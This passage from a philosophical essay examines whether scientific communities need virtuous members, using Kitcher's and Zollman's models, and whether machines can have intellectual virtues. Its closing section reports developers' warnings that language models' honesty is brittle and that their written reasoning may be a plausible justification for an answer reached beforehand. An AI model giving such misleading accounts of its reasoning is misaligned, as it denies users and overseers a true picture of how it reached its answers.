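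To tell these possibilities apart, researchers would have to look for discoveries by people who lack the trait. A single clear case would show that an individual can do without it. Finding no such cases would support a causal requirement, but only under the conditions in which the people studied had worked. If every grant lasts three years and every rejection threatens a career, perhaps only tenacious people make discoveries, while others might also make them under more forgiving conditions. Credé points out that nobody has yet established whether grit, or either of its parts, is necessary for good performance even though it isn't sufficient.

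The evidence so far supports a modest causal claim. Persistence and curiosity seem to help, persistence helps much more when people learn from their failures, and supportive circumstances may partly substitute for courage. The evidence does not show that any of these three traits is irreplaceable.

No study of this kind could establish a constitutive requirement. To test whether a trait improves inquiry, researchers must measure the quality of the inquiry independently of the trait, so they count grades, grants or citations. Anyone who thinks that wanting to know is part of good inquiry will object that these counts leave it out. Researchers could include the desire to know in their measure, but then every good inquirer would have it by definition.

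## Can a community inquire well if its members lack the virtues?

Marta's institute could learn how the wilt spreads even if she gave up on insects, as long as somebody else took over the traps. The result would be the same if that person cared only about the bonus, as Paul does. A community needs its members, between them, to try enough of the promising approaches, report what they find, and eventually agree on the right answer. Philosophers have used simple mathematical models to study whether people with few intellectual virtues could manage this. Some have concluded that such people could do it better than people with many.

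### Spreading out for the sake of a prize

Kitcher (1990), in *The Division of Cognitive Labor*, used an example from the 1780s, when chemists were giving up the theory that burning things release a substance called phlogiston. He imagined that at noon one day an experiment by Antoine Lavoisier lowered the probability of the phlogiston theory from 0.51 to 0.49. If every chemist had judged the evidence perfectly, the whole profession would have worked on phlogiston all morning and on Lavoisier's chemistry all afternoon. Kitcher thought such a community would be badly run, because it is better to have people working on both theories when the evidence is so evenly balanced.

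He then imagined some chemists who want to know the structure of a very important molecule. They can photograph it with X-rays, or they can guess and build toy models. They all agree that X-rays give each chemist the better chance, so they all use X-rays. But only the models would have worked, so the chemists never find the structure.

The following numbers are illustrative and not Kitcher's own. There are ten chemists, and exactly one of the two methods is right for this molecule, though chemists using the right method may still fail. If *n* chemists use X-rays, their chance of finding the structure is 0.6(1 − 0.5^*n*). If *n* chemists build models, it is 0.3(1 − 0.5^*n*). One chemist using X-rays therefore has a 30 per cent chance, and two have a 45 per cent chance between them. Each further chemist adds half as much as the one before, and the total approaches a limit of 60 per cent.

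| Using X-rays / building models | Chance that the community succeeds | Each X-ray user's chance of a prize | Each model-builder's chance of a prize |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 / 0 | 60% | 6.0% | – |
| 9 / 1 | 75% | 6.7% | 15.0% |
| 8 / 2 | 82% | 7.5% | 11.3% |
| 7 / 3 | 86% | 8.5% | 8.8% |
| 6 / 4 | 87% | 9.8% | 7.0% |

Chemists who each want to use the method most likely to be right will all choose X-rays, and the community will have about a 0.60 chance of success. If six used X-rays and four built models, the chance would be about 0.87.

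Now suppose the chemists want only the prize for the discovery, and everyone who used the successful method is equally likely to win it. When all ten use X-rays, each has a 6 per cent chance. The first to switch to models raises her chance to 15 per cent, because she has no rivals there. A second and a third chemist also gain by switching. A fourth would lose, because her chance would fall from 8.5 to 7 per cent. The community therefore settles with seven chemists using X-rays and three using models, and its chance of success is 86 per cent, almost the best possible.

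Kitcher concluded that a thirst for fame and fortune, which people usually expect to interfere with science, might help a community divide its work sensibly. But each truth-seeker in his story wants to be in the group that gets the right answer. Whitcomb describes curiosity as a desire that only knowing the answer can satisfy, and a curious chemist could learn the answer from someone else's discovery. She would therefore ask where her own work would add most. She would add less than a tenth of a percentage point to the community's chance of success as the tenth person on X-rays, but 15 points as the first person on models. Ten chemists who reasoned like this would settle at six and four and do slightly better than the prize-seekers.

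Kitcher recognised that such people were possible and called them altruistically rational. He thought their ideal was rather different from what philosophers usually mean by rationality, and doubted that real scientists would live up to it. His doubt seems fair, because four of the chemists would have to spend years on a method they expected to fail. So the model shows that ambition can stand in for the rarer concern about what the whole community finds out, but not that ambition is better for science than the love of truth.

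Ambition also fails to spread chemists across methods under some conditions. If models yield nothing unless at least three people build them together, a chemist who switches alone has no chance of the prize, so all ten will stay with X-rays. Kitcher's remedy was to let laboratory heads move their students with them. In the example, three people who switched together would each have an 8.8 per cent chance of the prize instead of 6 per cent. A somewhat autocratic laboratory might therefore make a community more flexible.

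Kitcher also assumes that the prize-seekers know roughly how promising each method is and how many people are using it. He defended this idealisation by saying that philosophers make the same sort when they assign exact probabilities to theories. A more serious assumption is that everyone can tell whether a proposed structure is correct. If they couldn't, a chemist who wanted only the prize could invent a structure and claim the prize for it.

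People also stick with unpopular approaches for reasons other than prizes. In the 1920s and 1930s, geophysicists seemed to have proved that no force could move the continents, but the geologist Alexander du Toit kept developing Alfred Wegener's theory that the continents had drifted apart. Kitcher allowed that du Toit may have been irrational to continue, but thought geology was better off because he did.

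### Agreeing too soon

Doctors once had two explanations for stomach ulcers, acid and bacteria. In 1954 Palmer, an American specialist, examined tissue from more than 1,000 patients and found no bacteria living in their stomachs, but he had used a stain that hardly shows the relevant species. Most researchers then dropped the bacterial explanation for more than twenty years. A Greek doctor, John Lykoudis, began treating ulcer patients with antibiotics in 1958, apparently with great success, but he could not get his results published and the authorities eventually fined him. Robin Warren saw the bacteria in 1979. His colleague Barry Marshall was so frustrated by other doctors' disbelief that he drank a solution of the bacteria, fell ill, and cured himself with antibiotics. Warren and Marshall won a Nobel Prize in 2005.

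The philosopher Kevin Zollman used this history in 2010 to introduce a model of how scientists share results. He pointed out that no individual had behaved badly. Researchers had trusted a large, careful study over a few scattered reports, much as Polanyi thought scientific authority requires. The problem seemed to be that everyone had read the same study and believed it at once.

Zollman's model runs on a computer. Each simulated scientist, who might be a doctor choosing between two treatments, goes through the same steps in every round:

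1. She has an estimate of how often each treatment succeeds, which starts at random.
2. She gives the treatment with the higher estimate to 1,000 patients. She never tries the one she thinks worse.
3. She sees her own results and those of the colleagues she is connected to.
4. She revises her estimates by Bayes's rule, the standard formula for changing a probability in the light of new evidence, and the next round begins.

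After 10,000 rounds, Zollman checked whether everyone had settled on the better treatment.

The second step can leave an inquirer stuck with a false belief. Suppose a doctor believes that one treatment works for 25 per cent of patients and another for 75 per cent. She is right about the second, but the first actually works for 80 per cent. She will prescribe the second to everybody and get the results she expected, so she will never learn of her mistake unless a colleague is using the first.

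Zollman compared three networks of scientists. In a ring, each scientist sees the results of two neighbours. In a wheel, one scientist in the middle also exchanges results with everyone else. In a complete network, all the scientists see each other's results. Scientists in the ring found the better treatment most often. Those in the complete network found it least often, though they reached agreement fastest.

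Bad luck explains the difference. In these simulations one treatment succeeded half the time and the other 49.9 per cent of the time. With so small a gap, if each treatment is given to 1,000 patients, the worse one will do better about 47 times out of 100. In a complete network, an unlucky run for the better treatment can lead everyone to abandon it in the same round, and then nobody produces the evidence that would change their minds. In a ring, only a few people see the unlucky run. The others keep using the better treatment, and their neighbours gradually switch to it after seeing the results.

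Stubbornness can have the same effect. The model represents a scientist's starting belief as a number of imaginary past successes and failures. If she starts with two of each, her estimate of the success rate is 50 per cent, and three failures in a row lower it to 2 out of 7, or 29 per cent. If she starts with 500 of each, three failures lower it only to 49.9 per cent. When Zollman gave his scientists beliefs strong enough to withstand many batches of results, the complete network became the most reliable of the three. A single run of unlucky results could not change everyone's mind, and because every scientist received all the evidence, even those with strong opinions were eventually persuaded by it.

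The two remedies work badly together. Stubborn scientists in a ring often failed to agree within 10,000 rounds, because each saw too little evidence to change her mind. Zollman concluded that a community needs "transient diversity", disagreement that lasts long enough for both options to be tested properly, then ends.

### How much depends on the numbers

The ring's advantage in reliability depends on the gap between the two options being as small as a tenth of a percentage point. *In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?* (Rosenstock, Bruner and O'Connor, 2017) reran an earlier version of Zollman's model with a wider range of settings. With ten scientists and 1,000 trials a round, the advantage was already below 2 per cent when the better option succeeded 51 per cent of the time instead of 50.1. There was no advantage at 52.5 per cent or above. Larger communities also gained less from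 the ring. With 100 scientists and Zollman's original gap, the complete network found the better option in 99.12 per cent of runs and the ring in all of them, but the complete network took 20 rounds on average and the ring took 1,977.

Rosenstock and her co-authors never found a setting in this model where the ring did worse in the end. The ring helps only when the problem is hard because there are few researchers, the samples are small or the options are nearly equal. Nobody knows how many real communities face such problems, so they thought their results should make people less confident that scientists would do better by talking less. They also found it odd to restrict the flow of data in exactly the cases where data are scarce. They preferred to have some scientists keep investigating both theories, or to require a minimum amount of data before anyone accepts or rejects a theory.

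This weakens the case for isolation more than the case for stubbornness. Transient diversity remained necessary in all the models that Rosenstock and colleagues discussed, and they recommended stubborn scientists as one remedy.

They also re-examined a model by Erich Kummerfeld and Zollman in which scientists sometimes try the option they think worse. The ring did better when the scientists did this rarely, and the complete network did better when they did it often, as in simulations where the rate was 35 per cent. Trying something you expect to be worse, to see what happens, is close to the exploratory side of curiosity. Zollman's original scientists lack it, and he defended this partly by arguing that science rewards current success. The ring helps them because it keeps a few of them on the neglected option by accident. In these models, poor communication partly makes up for a lack of curiosity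 but does harm once scientists are curious.

A further line of work gives the scientists a fault that most people would call a vice. Confirmation bias is the tendency to favour evidence that agrees with what one already believes. Nathan Gabriel and Cailin O'Connor added it to Zollman's model by letting each scientist ignore some of her neighbours' results, though never her own. If she thought beforehand that a result had probability λ, she accepts it with probability

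λ^*t*

where *t* measures how intolerant she is. At *t* = 0 she accepts everything. If *t* = 1, she accepts a result to which she had given a 5 per cent chance only 5 per cent of the time, and if *t* = 0.5 she accepts it 22 per cent of the time.

The more biased the scientists were in this way, the more often the group settled on the better option, although it took longer. The benefit mostly disappeared when Gabriel and O'Connor made the scientists discard every result below a fixed probability. Groups then tended to split into camps that no longer influenced each other, and with a strict enough threshold fewer people ended up with true beliefs.

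The two rules resemble two kinds of stubborn person. Someone biased in the first way is hard to persuade, but enough evidence will change her mind. Someone biased in the second way is like Victor, who could not be swayed about the phone masts by any meter reading. Only the first kind of person reliably helps the group.

In *Moderate confirmation bias enhances collective decision-making*, Bergerot, Barfuss and Romanczuk also found that the bias can help a group. They used a different model, in which agents watch one another's choices and rewards and learn more from the ones that suit their beliefs. This is some evidence that the effect does not depend on one formula. But in both models the agents choose between two given options with uncertain rewards, and in real science someone first has to think of the options.

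### The independence thesis

In *The Independence Thesis* (2011), Mayo-Wilson, Zollman and Danks generalized the idea behind these models. Their thesis is that rational individuals can form an irrational group, and irrational individuals can form a rational one. If both are true, advice that is good for a lone inquirer may be bad for a community, and vice versa.

As the standard of success for their proofs, they counted a method as good if the chance that its user picks the best available option approaches certainty as inquiry continues indefinitely.

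A group of researchers choosing among several treatments illustrates the second half of the thesis. Each researcher has a favourite, which she uses in round *n* with probability 1/*n*. Otherwise she uses whichever treatment has done best in the results she has seen. She is unreliable on her own, because if her favourite happens to work the first time, she may never try anything else. But if every treatment is somebody's favourite, and results can pass from neighbour to neighbour between any two members of the group, all of them will end up using the best treatment.

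The method works because the numbers 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on have no finite sum. Their sum is about 7.5 after a thousand rounds and about 14 after a million. The best treatment's champion therefore tries it less and less often but never stops altogether, so an early run of bad luck cannot rule it out permanently.

In an example of the first half, a researcher tries a treatment at random with probability 1/*n* on her *n*th trial and otherwise uses the best so far. Working alone, she will eventually find the best treatment. But suppose she experiments less when she has colleagues to learn from, which sounds reasonable. With two neighbours who each do as much work as she does, her probability might fall to 1/*n*³. These probabilities add up to only about 1.2, however long she goes on, so she can expect to make roughly one random trial in her career. If everyone relies on everyone else like this,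 the group may settle on a poor treatment that any of them would have rejected if she had worked alone.

Only half of the thesis holds under a stricter standard. Mayo-Wilson and colleagues also considered methods that lead a person to the best option regardless of her network and what others in it do. If every member of a group uses such a method, the group succeeds too, so individuals who are good by this standard never form a bad group. But a group can meet the standard even if none of its members does.

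These results concern the long run, which may be very long. A million rounds have passed by the time the champion of the best treatment makes her fourteenth trial. The results therefore offer little reassurance to a funder deciding whether to support Marta for a fifth summer.

Rich and Liu (2024), in *The Independence Thesis in Practice*, are sceptical that real groups of irrational people often do well. They discuss information cascades, in which people choose one after another and can see earlier choices. If the first few diners on a street all pick the same restaurant, later ones have reason to follow them, even those whose own information favours the place next door. Their choices then give nobody any new information. A diner who trusts her own information instead may be making a mistake from her own point of view, but she helps everyone who chooses after her. Rich and Liu propose treating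 cascades as a matter of cooperation in gaining knowledge, in which case the independent diner may be generous rather than irrational.

The same could be true of some stubborn scientists. If Marta keeps studying insects partly because all her colleagues are studying soil, her persistence is a sensible response to what they are doing. An observer who considered only her evidence would mistake it for a vice.

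### Private vices

Other philosophers think the traits really are vices but benefit communities anyway. Paul Smart named this "Mandevillian intelligence", after Bernard Mandeville, who argued in the early eighteenth century that private vices such as greed and vanity make a nation prosperous. Adam Morton's examples include nosiness, obsessiveness, wishful thinking, denial and partisanship. A partisan looks harder than a neutral person for flaws in the other side's case, so two opposed partisans may give their audience a more complete set of arguments than two fair-minded colleagues would.

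Neil Levy and Mark Alfano extend the argument beyond science. Much of what human groups know has built up over generations, through people who copied their elders without asking why. Bitter cassava, a staple root in the tropics, contains compounds that release cyanide. In parts of the Amazon, women scrape, grate, wash and boil it and leave it for days before they bake it. If an inquisitive cook left out some of the steps, the cassava might taste fine, and the damage from small doses would take years to appear. She would conclude that the steps were a waste of time, whereas a neighbour who followed them without question would keep her family healthy.

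The cassava case shows that deference can preserve knowledge. It is weaker evidence about inquiry, because the neighbour isn't trying to find anything out and a community of perfect imitators would never have developed the method.

A debate between partisans benefits its audience only if some of the audience listen to both sides, and a room full of partisans would learn nothing from it. Similarly, in the models, stubborn scientists help when evidence reaches them and can eventually change their minds, or when others nearby are more open to persuasion. So a vice that helps a community when a few members have it may be ruinous if they all do. The best-known cases also make stubbornness look better than it is, because Lykoudis and du Toit turned out to be right.

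A trait can benefit a community and still make its owner a worse thinker, so a useful vice isn't necessarily a virtue. Sosa's early definition ties a virtue to the surplus of truth over error in the person's own beliefs, and on the evidence of the time, du Toit's fellow geologists were more likely to be right than he was. Baehr would ask whether the person cares about truth, and a prize-seeker doesn't.

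### What the members still have to supply

Cedric Paternotte and Milena Ivanova, who examined virtues and vices in scientific practice in 2017, accept that vices can widen the range of theories that scientists consider. But scientists also have to find out which theory is right, and at that stage the models rely on good behaviour that is easy to overlook.

Above all, they rely on honesty. Zollman's scientists report every result accurately. If ten of them each give the worse treatment to 1,000 patients per round, they will record 4,990 successes in total on average, compared with 5,000 for the better treatment. If one of the ten adds ten false successes to her report each round, the difference disappears. More data eventually corrects scientists who are stubborn but honest, but it will not reveal this error, because the false successes increase in proportion to the true ones.

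Kitcher wrote that vices "from greed to fraud" may play a constructive role. His model supports this for greed, but it assumes that everyone can recognise a wrong answer, so it doesn't support the claim about fraud. Bennett Holman and Justin Bruner modelled a network that included agents who only wanted to sway the others, as a company might want to sway the doctors who prescribe its drug. In their model, better-connected communities did better, which reverses Zollman's advice.

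The members also need to care at least some about evidence. The researchers with favourites switch to whatever has done best, and the moderately biased ones eventually change their minds. Mayo-Wilson and colleagues likewise concluded from their theorems that successful science needs methods that can respond to and learn from evidence.

Neither requirement amounts to a virtue in Zagzebski's sense. A scientist might report honestly because she fears an audit, and follow the evidence because her bonus depends on results. The community needs her to report accurately and be willing to change course. These are causal requirements, and replication, shared data and penalties for fraud can help to meet them. But people have to run these safeguards, and a profession could soon no longer rely on them if the auditors also cheated whenever they could.

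Tenacity and courage are easier for a community to replace. Secure jobs can partly substitute for courage, and a funder could keep both explanations of the wilt under study by paying one team to study insects and another to study soil. Neither team would have to believe in its approach more than the evidence allows. *Maintaining Transient Diversity Is a General Principle for Improving Collective Problem Solving* lists ways to keep several solutions under consideration that depend on individual psychology, imperfect communication or group structure. If these all have the same effect, no single one is indispensable, and repeated attempts by AI systems might one day provide another.

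But someone has to choose the arrangement. In Kitcher's model, the prize draws people to the neglected method without anyone directing them. Viola (2015), in *Some remarks on the division of cognitive labor*, argues that a good distribution doesn't depend on this invisible hand alone, because institutions inside and outside science also affect it. A prize committee that honoured only work with X-rays would keep all ten chemists on X-rays. A funder that funds two teams must first see that the second approach deserves support, and in Marta's case everyone else at the institute thought it didn't. So institutions can reduce the need for members to have the virtues, but the people who design them need good judgement about what is worth trying.

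The models also understate how much a person can lose by being stubborn. A simulated doctor loses nothing by continuing to use an unpopular treatment, whereas the authorities fined Lykoudis, and Marta may lose her post.

Every member of these communities is still an agent of some kind. Kitcher's chemists want a prize, notice what their rivals are doing and change their plans. Zollman's scientists are much simpler, each just a few numbers and a rule, but they represent people who want their treatments to work, and they switch treatments when the results change. The models show that a group can sometimes inquire well without its individual members desiring to know. But those members still pursue goals, so the models leave open whether a community could inquire if none of its members wanted anything.

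## Can a machine have intellectual virtues, or only their effects?

If anything could inquire without wanting to know, a machine would be the obvious candidate. Polanyi took up the question in 1949, when only a handful of electronic computers existed. On 27 October, he joined the mathematicians Alan Turing and Max Newman and the brain surgeon Geoffrey Jefferson in a discussion of the mind and the computing machine, held by the philosophy department at the University of Manchester. The minutes survive as *The Mind and the Computing Machine*, by Turing and others. Blum (2010) printed them in *Michael Polanyi* with the statement Polanyi had written for the discussion.

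### Rules and the people who use them

Polanyi assumed that a computing machine can do only what a person could do by handling symbols according to exact rules. He then argued that the mind can do more. His main argument used a theorem that Kurt Gödel had announced in 1930:

1. Take any consistent set of axioms that is strong enough for arithmetic. Gödel showed how to construct a sentence that amounts to the claim "these axioms do not prove this sentence".
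2. If the axioms are consistent, they cannot prove the sentence, so it is true.
3. A person who follows this reasoning can accept the sentence and add it to the axioms.
4. The enlarged set has an unprovable sentence of its own, so she can repeat the process for ever.
5. She therefore has an inexhaustible way of finding truths that no fixed set of rules contains, and no machine can do the same.

Newman replied that the new sentences come from a definite rule, so a machine can produce them too. An unknown reader, who Blum thinks may have been Turing, had already made similar objections in the margins of Polanyi's statement. Where Polanyi wrote that our minds are not subject to the limits of a formal language, the reader wrote "But they are".

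Newman was right about the procedure, and what the person adds at step 3 is less than Polanyi claimed. We can see only that Gödel's sentence is true if the axioms are consistent, and a machine can prove that much from the same axioms. To conclude that the sentence is true, a person has to trust the axioms, and she may be wrong to. Gottlob Frege trusted the axioms on which he hoped to base arithmetic, but in 1902 Bertrand Russell showed him that they led to a contradiction. So the argument shows that accepting the sentence takes commitment, in Polanyi's sense of staking oneself on a claim that could be false, but it doesn't show that a machine would get fewer right answers.

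Polanyi also argued that no set of rules can settle its own application. Reformers in France and Switzerland had tried to make judges apply the law without interpreting it, but interpretations of the legal codes accumulated anyway. Kant had called judgment a talent that people can practise but nobody can teach. Polanyi inferred that no machine could have judgment, although scientists need it whenever they decide which empirical conclusions to accept.

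In the discussion, Polanyi put the contrast more simply, saying that one can fully specify a machine but not a mind. Turing answered that people call the mind unspecifiable only because nobody has specified it yet. He added that nobody could discover the program inside even a fairly simple machine, and that we are in the same position with the brain. Our failure to find the brain's rules is therefore poor evidence that it has none. Polanyi replied that accepting someone as a person means accepting that they have functions nobody has specified. That may be true of how we treat people, but it doesn't settle whether anyone could specify those functions.

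Somebody also asked whether one could give a machine a purpose. Turing thought trial and error could do it, and defined purpose as "use of previous combinations plus trial and error". His definition describes fairly well how Marta improves her insect traps, but not why she wants to catch insects.

In a 1939 paper on logic, which Blum discusses, Turing imagined finding a proof by going through every possible proof in order, so that "ingenuity is replaced by patience". In a footnote, he deliberately left out "that most important faculty which distinguishes topics of interest from others". Polanyi attributed this faculty to intellectual passion. The two men disagreed less than one might expect, because Turing was explaining how to find out whether a given statement is true, not how to choose a statement worth investigating.

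In *Personal Knowledge*, Polanyi extended his argument to the most ordinary uses of a formal system. Somebody has to recognise the symbols and know what they mean, take the axioms to assert something, and accept that a proof demonstrates its conclusion. He thought formal methods could reduce these personal acts, but that trying to eliminate them was nonsensical. He added that a machine is a machine only for someone who relies on it for a purpose. If a spreadsheet shows 0.31 at the bottom of a column, for example, Marta has to read the figure as the share of trees with the wilt and trust the program that produced it.

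This is a good account of tools, but people rely on other people in the same way. The head of the institute uses Paul's trial reports for purposes Paul doesn't share, and Paul still understands what he wrote. So even if people use a machine only for their own purposes, that doesn't settle whether the machine understands anything.

### Skills that nobody wrote down

In 1949 a programmer had to write out every rule a computer followed, but today's systems learn most of their skills from examples. In *AI algorithms as (un)virtuous knowers*, Van Eyghen (2025) describes how developers train a neural network, a program loosely modelled on the connections between brain cells, to recognise animals. They give it thousands of labelled pictures, and it adjusts its internal numbers until it can sort new pictures correctly. It may come to respond to tails, although the developers never defined a tail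 for it.

Suppose that Marta's institute trains a network on 10,000 photographs of olive leaves that she has labelled as healthy or infected. The network might learn to recognise early wilt as well as she does, even though she could never have written down how she does it. Polanyi called this sort of skill tacit, so he was wrong to infer that a machine cannot have a skill that nobody can teach by rules. Kant's remark that people acquire judgment by practice is consistent with this, because training a network is a kind of practice.

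A defender of Polanyi could point out that the network still works by exact arithmetic, and that anyone could print all its numbers. But nobody could read a rule for recognising wilt from the printout, as Turing's remark about simple machines would lead us to expect. So we can specify every part of a system without being able to state what it has learned.

Learning counts much less against Polanyi's claim about commitment. Marta decided that wilt was worth recognising, and she supplied the labels. When the network classifies a leaf as infected, it doesn't seem to be staking anything on the answer.

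### Giving a damn

The philosopher John Haugeland made a similar point more bluntly in *Understanding Natural Language* (1979), where he wrote that the trouble with artificial intelligence is that computers don't "give a damn". To follow a story, he argued, a reader has to understand why a character is ashamed or proud, and only a being that cares who it is could understand this. On his view, computers have no such stake in their own lives.

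In later essays Haugeland applied the idea to science. He argued that good researchers refuse to put up with results that their understanding of the subject rules out. If Marta's records showed the same marked insect in two valleys at the same minute, she would have to check the clocks and the marks. If those were in order, she would have to ask whether she understood her own method. A program might store both entries without investigating the conflict.

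But a programmer can tell a computer to reject impossible entries. Turing had mentioned in 1949 that a machine could go back over whatever had led it to a contradiction. When Jefferson asked whether human beings do this, Turing replied that mathematicians do. So it isn't enough for Haugeland to say that computers tolerate contradictions. He has to say that the intolerance belongs to the programmer, who cares whether the records make sense, and that the machine only carries out her wishes.

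Brian Cantwell Smith, a philosopher and computer scientist influenced by Haugeland, distinguished reckoning from judgment in *The Promise of Artificial Intelligence* (2019). Reckoning is the calculation and pattern-finding that computers do superbly. Judgment is careful, dispassionate thought about a situation by someone committed to getting it right and prepared to act responsibly. Smith thought judgment requires understanding the difference between the world and one's representations of it, and being ready to revise those representations when they don't match the world. He argued that the AI methods of the time lacked judgment, but he did not extend this criticism to every possible machine.

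The leaf network illustrates his point. If Marta had mislabelled 200 leaves, training would push the network towards repeating her mistakes, because it measures the network's success against her labels. Marta cares about the leaves, so if she found the mistakes, she would correct the labels and be annoyed with herself.

Polanyi, Haugeland and Smith all think that machines lack some kind of caring, but caring can mean having a motive, a stake or a responsibility, and these are different. Paul has a stake in his trials but no desire for the answer. A retired amateur who records the brightness of stars may badly want to know how they change but have almost nothing to lose. A judge has a responsibility to decide a case correctly, and if she also has a stake in who wins, the law disqualifies her. Good judgment therefore does not require a stake in the outcome, and having one can spoil it.

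Haugeland's argument about stories is mainly about having a stake, Smith's is mainly about responsibility, and Polanyi's idea of commitment combines the two. Smith's judge must care about getting the answer right, which is close to the motive for truth that Zagzebski requires of every virtue.

Some of this is now harder to defend as a claim about what machines can do, because language models can explain why a character in a story is ashamed. Haugeland could say that they don't understand their own explanations, and he might be right. But then having a stake would be part of what understanding is, and lacking one would no longer explain any failure we can observe. Smith's argument still predicts trouble wherever a system's training signal doesn't match the world.

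### Virtue as behaviour

A functionalist would reply that a machine has a virtue if it reliably behaves as a virtuous inquirer would, whatever happens inside it. Van Eyghen adopts this definition only conditionally, to see what follows from it, and allows that it may leave out something essential. His conclusions differ from one trait to another.

| Trait | Van Eyghen's verdict | His main reason |
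|---|---|---|
| Accurate perception | Algorithms can surpass people | People see only a small area sharply and bright or moving objects distract them, while an algorithm processes the whole image |
| Fairness | Algorithms can surpass people | Developers can correct biased training data, and algorithms don't slip back into stereotypes when tired or rushed |
| Open-mindedness, care and thoroughness | Algorithms can show the behaviour | They can draw on many sources, and developers can penalise them for being too certain |
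| Creativity | People will probably keep an edge | Algorithms rely on mathematical models that tend to get stuck on temporary solutions |
| Intellectual autonomy | People will probably keep an edge | Programmers set an algorithm's goals and basic structure |

Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru found that commercial face-classification programs made errors on up to 34.7 per cent of darker-skinned women but only 0.8 per cent of lighter-skinned men. Van Eyghen claims only that developers can remove such faults, and reports several cases in which they reduced them. He also notes that nobody seems to have run a sound comparison between people and algorithms on the same task. People have to notice the bias and care enough to correct it, so an algorithm's fairness may depend a good deal on theirs.

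His verdict on open-mindedness is too generous. A program that reads fifty websites has considered only one view if all fifty copied the same press release. An open-minded person takes the opposing case seriously and can change her mind because of it. A functional account can require that too, but counting sources wouldn't test for it.

The discoveries AI systems make are better evidence of whether they are creative than whether their algorithms are deterministic. Van Eyghen denies that they are creative partly because algorithms often work deterministically, but a deterministic process can produce something nobody has seen before, and a programmer who wants chance can add random numbers.

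Van Eyghen accepts that computers have no motive for truth if a motive is a mental state. He suggests that they might have one if having a reason to act is enough, since their programmers built them to reach the truth. But that reason seems to belong to the programmers, and the same standard would give a thermostat a motive to keep the house warm.

The strength of the functional reply depends on which behaviour we count. Paul and Marta behave alike until his bonus starts to reward worthless trials. A functionalist should therefore compare a machine with a virtuous inquirer both under normal conditions and when the rewards change. If the machine behaved as Marta would after every change we could devise, the functionalist would say that nothing was missing. Zagzebski would still ask whether the machine wanted the truth, a question that no further experiment could settle.

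### A map with an empty square

Ohlhorst's *Virtues for AI* gives three ways to classify the virtues an AI system might have. The first is by domain, which may be moral, epistemic (concerned with knowledge), aesthetic or practical. The second is by the norm that makes the trait an excellence. For instance, a trait might be excellent because admirable people have it, because it suits the system's capacities, or because it serves some outside good such as truth. The third is by whether the virtue works as reliabilists or as responsibilists describe.

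Almost all the existing proposals for artificial virtues that he placed on this map were for moral virtues, such as justice and temperance. He found a few for epistemic virtues of the reliabilist kind, such as inventiveness, but none for the responsibilist kind, which involve caring about knowledge.

Ohlhorst thinks that reliabilist virtues are much easier to give a machine, because reliability is easy to test and requires no agency. Such virtues can be very narrow. Developers trained IBM's Watson to diagnose cancer from clinical data, but he suggests that it might give an arbitrary diagnosis if shown black-and-white photographs of the Teletubbies. He compares the abilities of such systems to a knife's virtue of being sharp, and contrasts them with the virtues of a knight.

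Ohlhorst also uses Sosa's idea of an auxiliary competence, which puts a person in a position to know something. For example, curiosity might make someone climb a mountain, from which she can see the whole valley. Ohlhorst suggests that an add-on that made ChatGPT check its answers against Wikipedia worked in a similar way, because it gave the system a useful habit without making it an agent. An auxiliary competence plays a causal role that something other than a character trait can evidently fill.

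Ohlhorst would require more for responsibilist virtue. A simple rule-following program always follows its rules, whereas a responsible person who learns a new rule weighs it against other considerations and sometimes makes an exception. He thought a system that could do this would be a step towards responsibilist virtue, and that the chatbots of 2023 could not reason at all. That judgement is now out of date, because language models accept new rules in plain words and weigh them against other instructions, although a system can weigh reasons without caring about the truth.

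### One leaf, several verdicts

Suppose the leaf network is right about 97 leaves in 100 and prompts the user for a second photograph when its confidence is low. On Sosa's early definition, it has an intellectual virtue with respect to olive leaves, in the conditions where it works well. In his later work, Sosa also asks whether it is right because it is competent. Perhaps Marta photographed most of the infected leaves on a blue tray, and the network learned to recognise the tray. It might still get 97 in 100 of her photographs right, but it would be detecting the tray instead of disease, and would fail on a white tray.

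If the network passes this test as well, reliabilists have no reason to deny it the virtue, and Ohlhorst could count the request for a second photograph as an auxiliary virtue. Zagzebski and Baehr could agree with the others about how the network performs on every leaf, but they would deny that it has any intellectual virtue, even if it never made a mistake, because it has no motive for truth.

A grower deciding whether to cut down a tree should side with the reliabilists, since he needs an answer that is right for the right reason. Someone deciding whom to admire, or whom to blame for a careless diagnosis, will find the responsibilists' question more useful. The two questions become connected when conditions change. If Marta discovered that she had been recognising trays, she would be appalled and start again, because she wants to know about leaves. Somebody else would have to find the same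 error in the network by testing it on a white tray.

Tenacity and courage raise another problem, because their definitions refer to what is difficult or dangerous for the inquirer. A program that tries 10,000 trap designs without getting tired may show no tenacity, although it does what a tenacious person would do. It is also hard to see what could threaten a program that its owners can restore from a copy after any mishap.

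One could conclude that machines need virtues of their own. *A for Artificial, but Also Alien* (2024) argues that even a very advanced AI would have virtues unlike ours because its body, needs and sense of time would be so different. Tabaczek, who starts from Thomas Aquinas's account of virtue, thinks it highly unlikely that anyone could design an AI with properly human virtues. He allows that more limited systems might be virtuous in some way, but asks whether we should describe them in human categories. This fits Zagzebski's remark that other intelligent species might have other virtues. A machine's counterpart of tenacity might be a tendency to stop at the right time, since it can continue without effort.

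### What developers hope for

Virtue language has spread well beyond philosophy. *AI Virtue* (Liu, 2026) studies its use in a collection of journal articles on AI and considers whether we need standards of good knowledge that depend less on how people worked before AI. Such a study is evidence of how researchers talk about AI systems, while developers' documents are evidence of what developers want to build.

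In *Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents*, Marchal, Chan and colleagues (2026), of Google DeepMind and Google Research, define an epistemic AI agent as a system that pursues goals such as knowledge without constant human input and changes what other people know. They argue that such an agent deserves trust only if it is competent, if others can check its claims and prove them wrong, and if it behaves in an epistemically virtuous way. The virtues they emphasise are truthfulness, honesty about the limits of one's knowledge, and a disposition to pursue accuracy and revise one's beliefs. These are the virtues of a good witness, but someone could have them all and still lack the tenacity that long, repetitive fieldwork requires.

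They take a functionalist view, on which an agent that reliably behaves in these ways does the job of a virtuous person "regardless of their internal states". They also want an agent to state the conditions under which its conclusion would no longer hold, as Marta might decide in advance what result would make her give up on insects.

Marchal and colleagues acknowledge that their framework describes a goal. They write that the honesty and truthfulness of the best current models are "somewhat limited and brittle", and that false statements persist. They also warn that the reasoning a model writes out may be a plausible justification for an answer it had already reached. So a model's statement that it has carefully considered the opposing view is weak evidence that it has.

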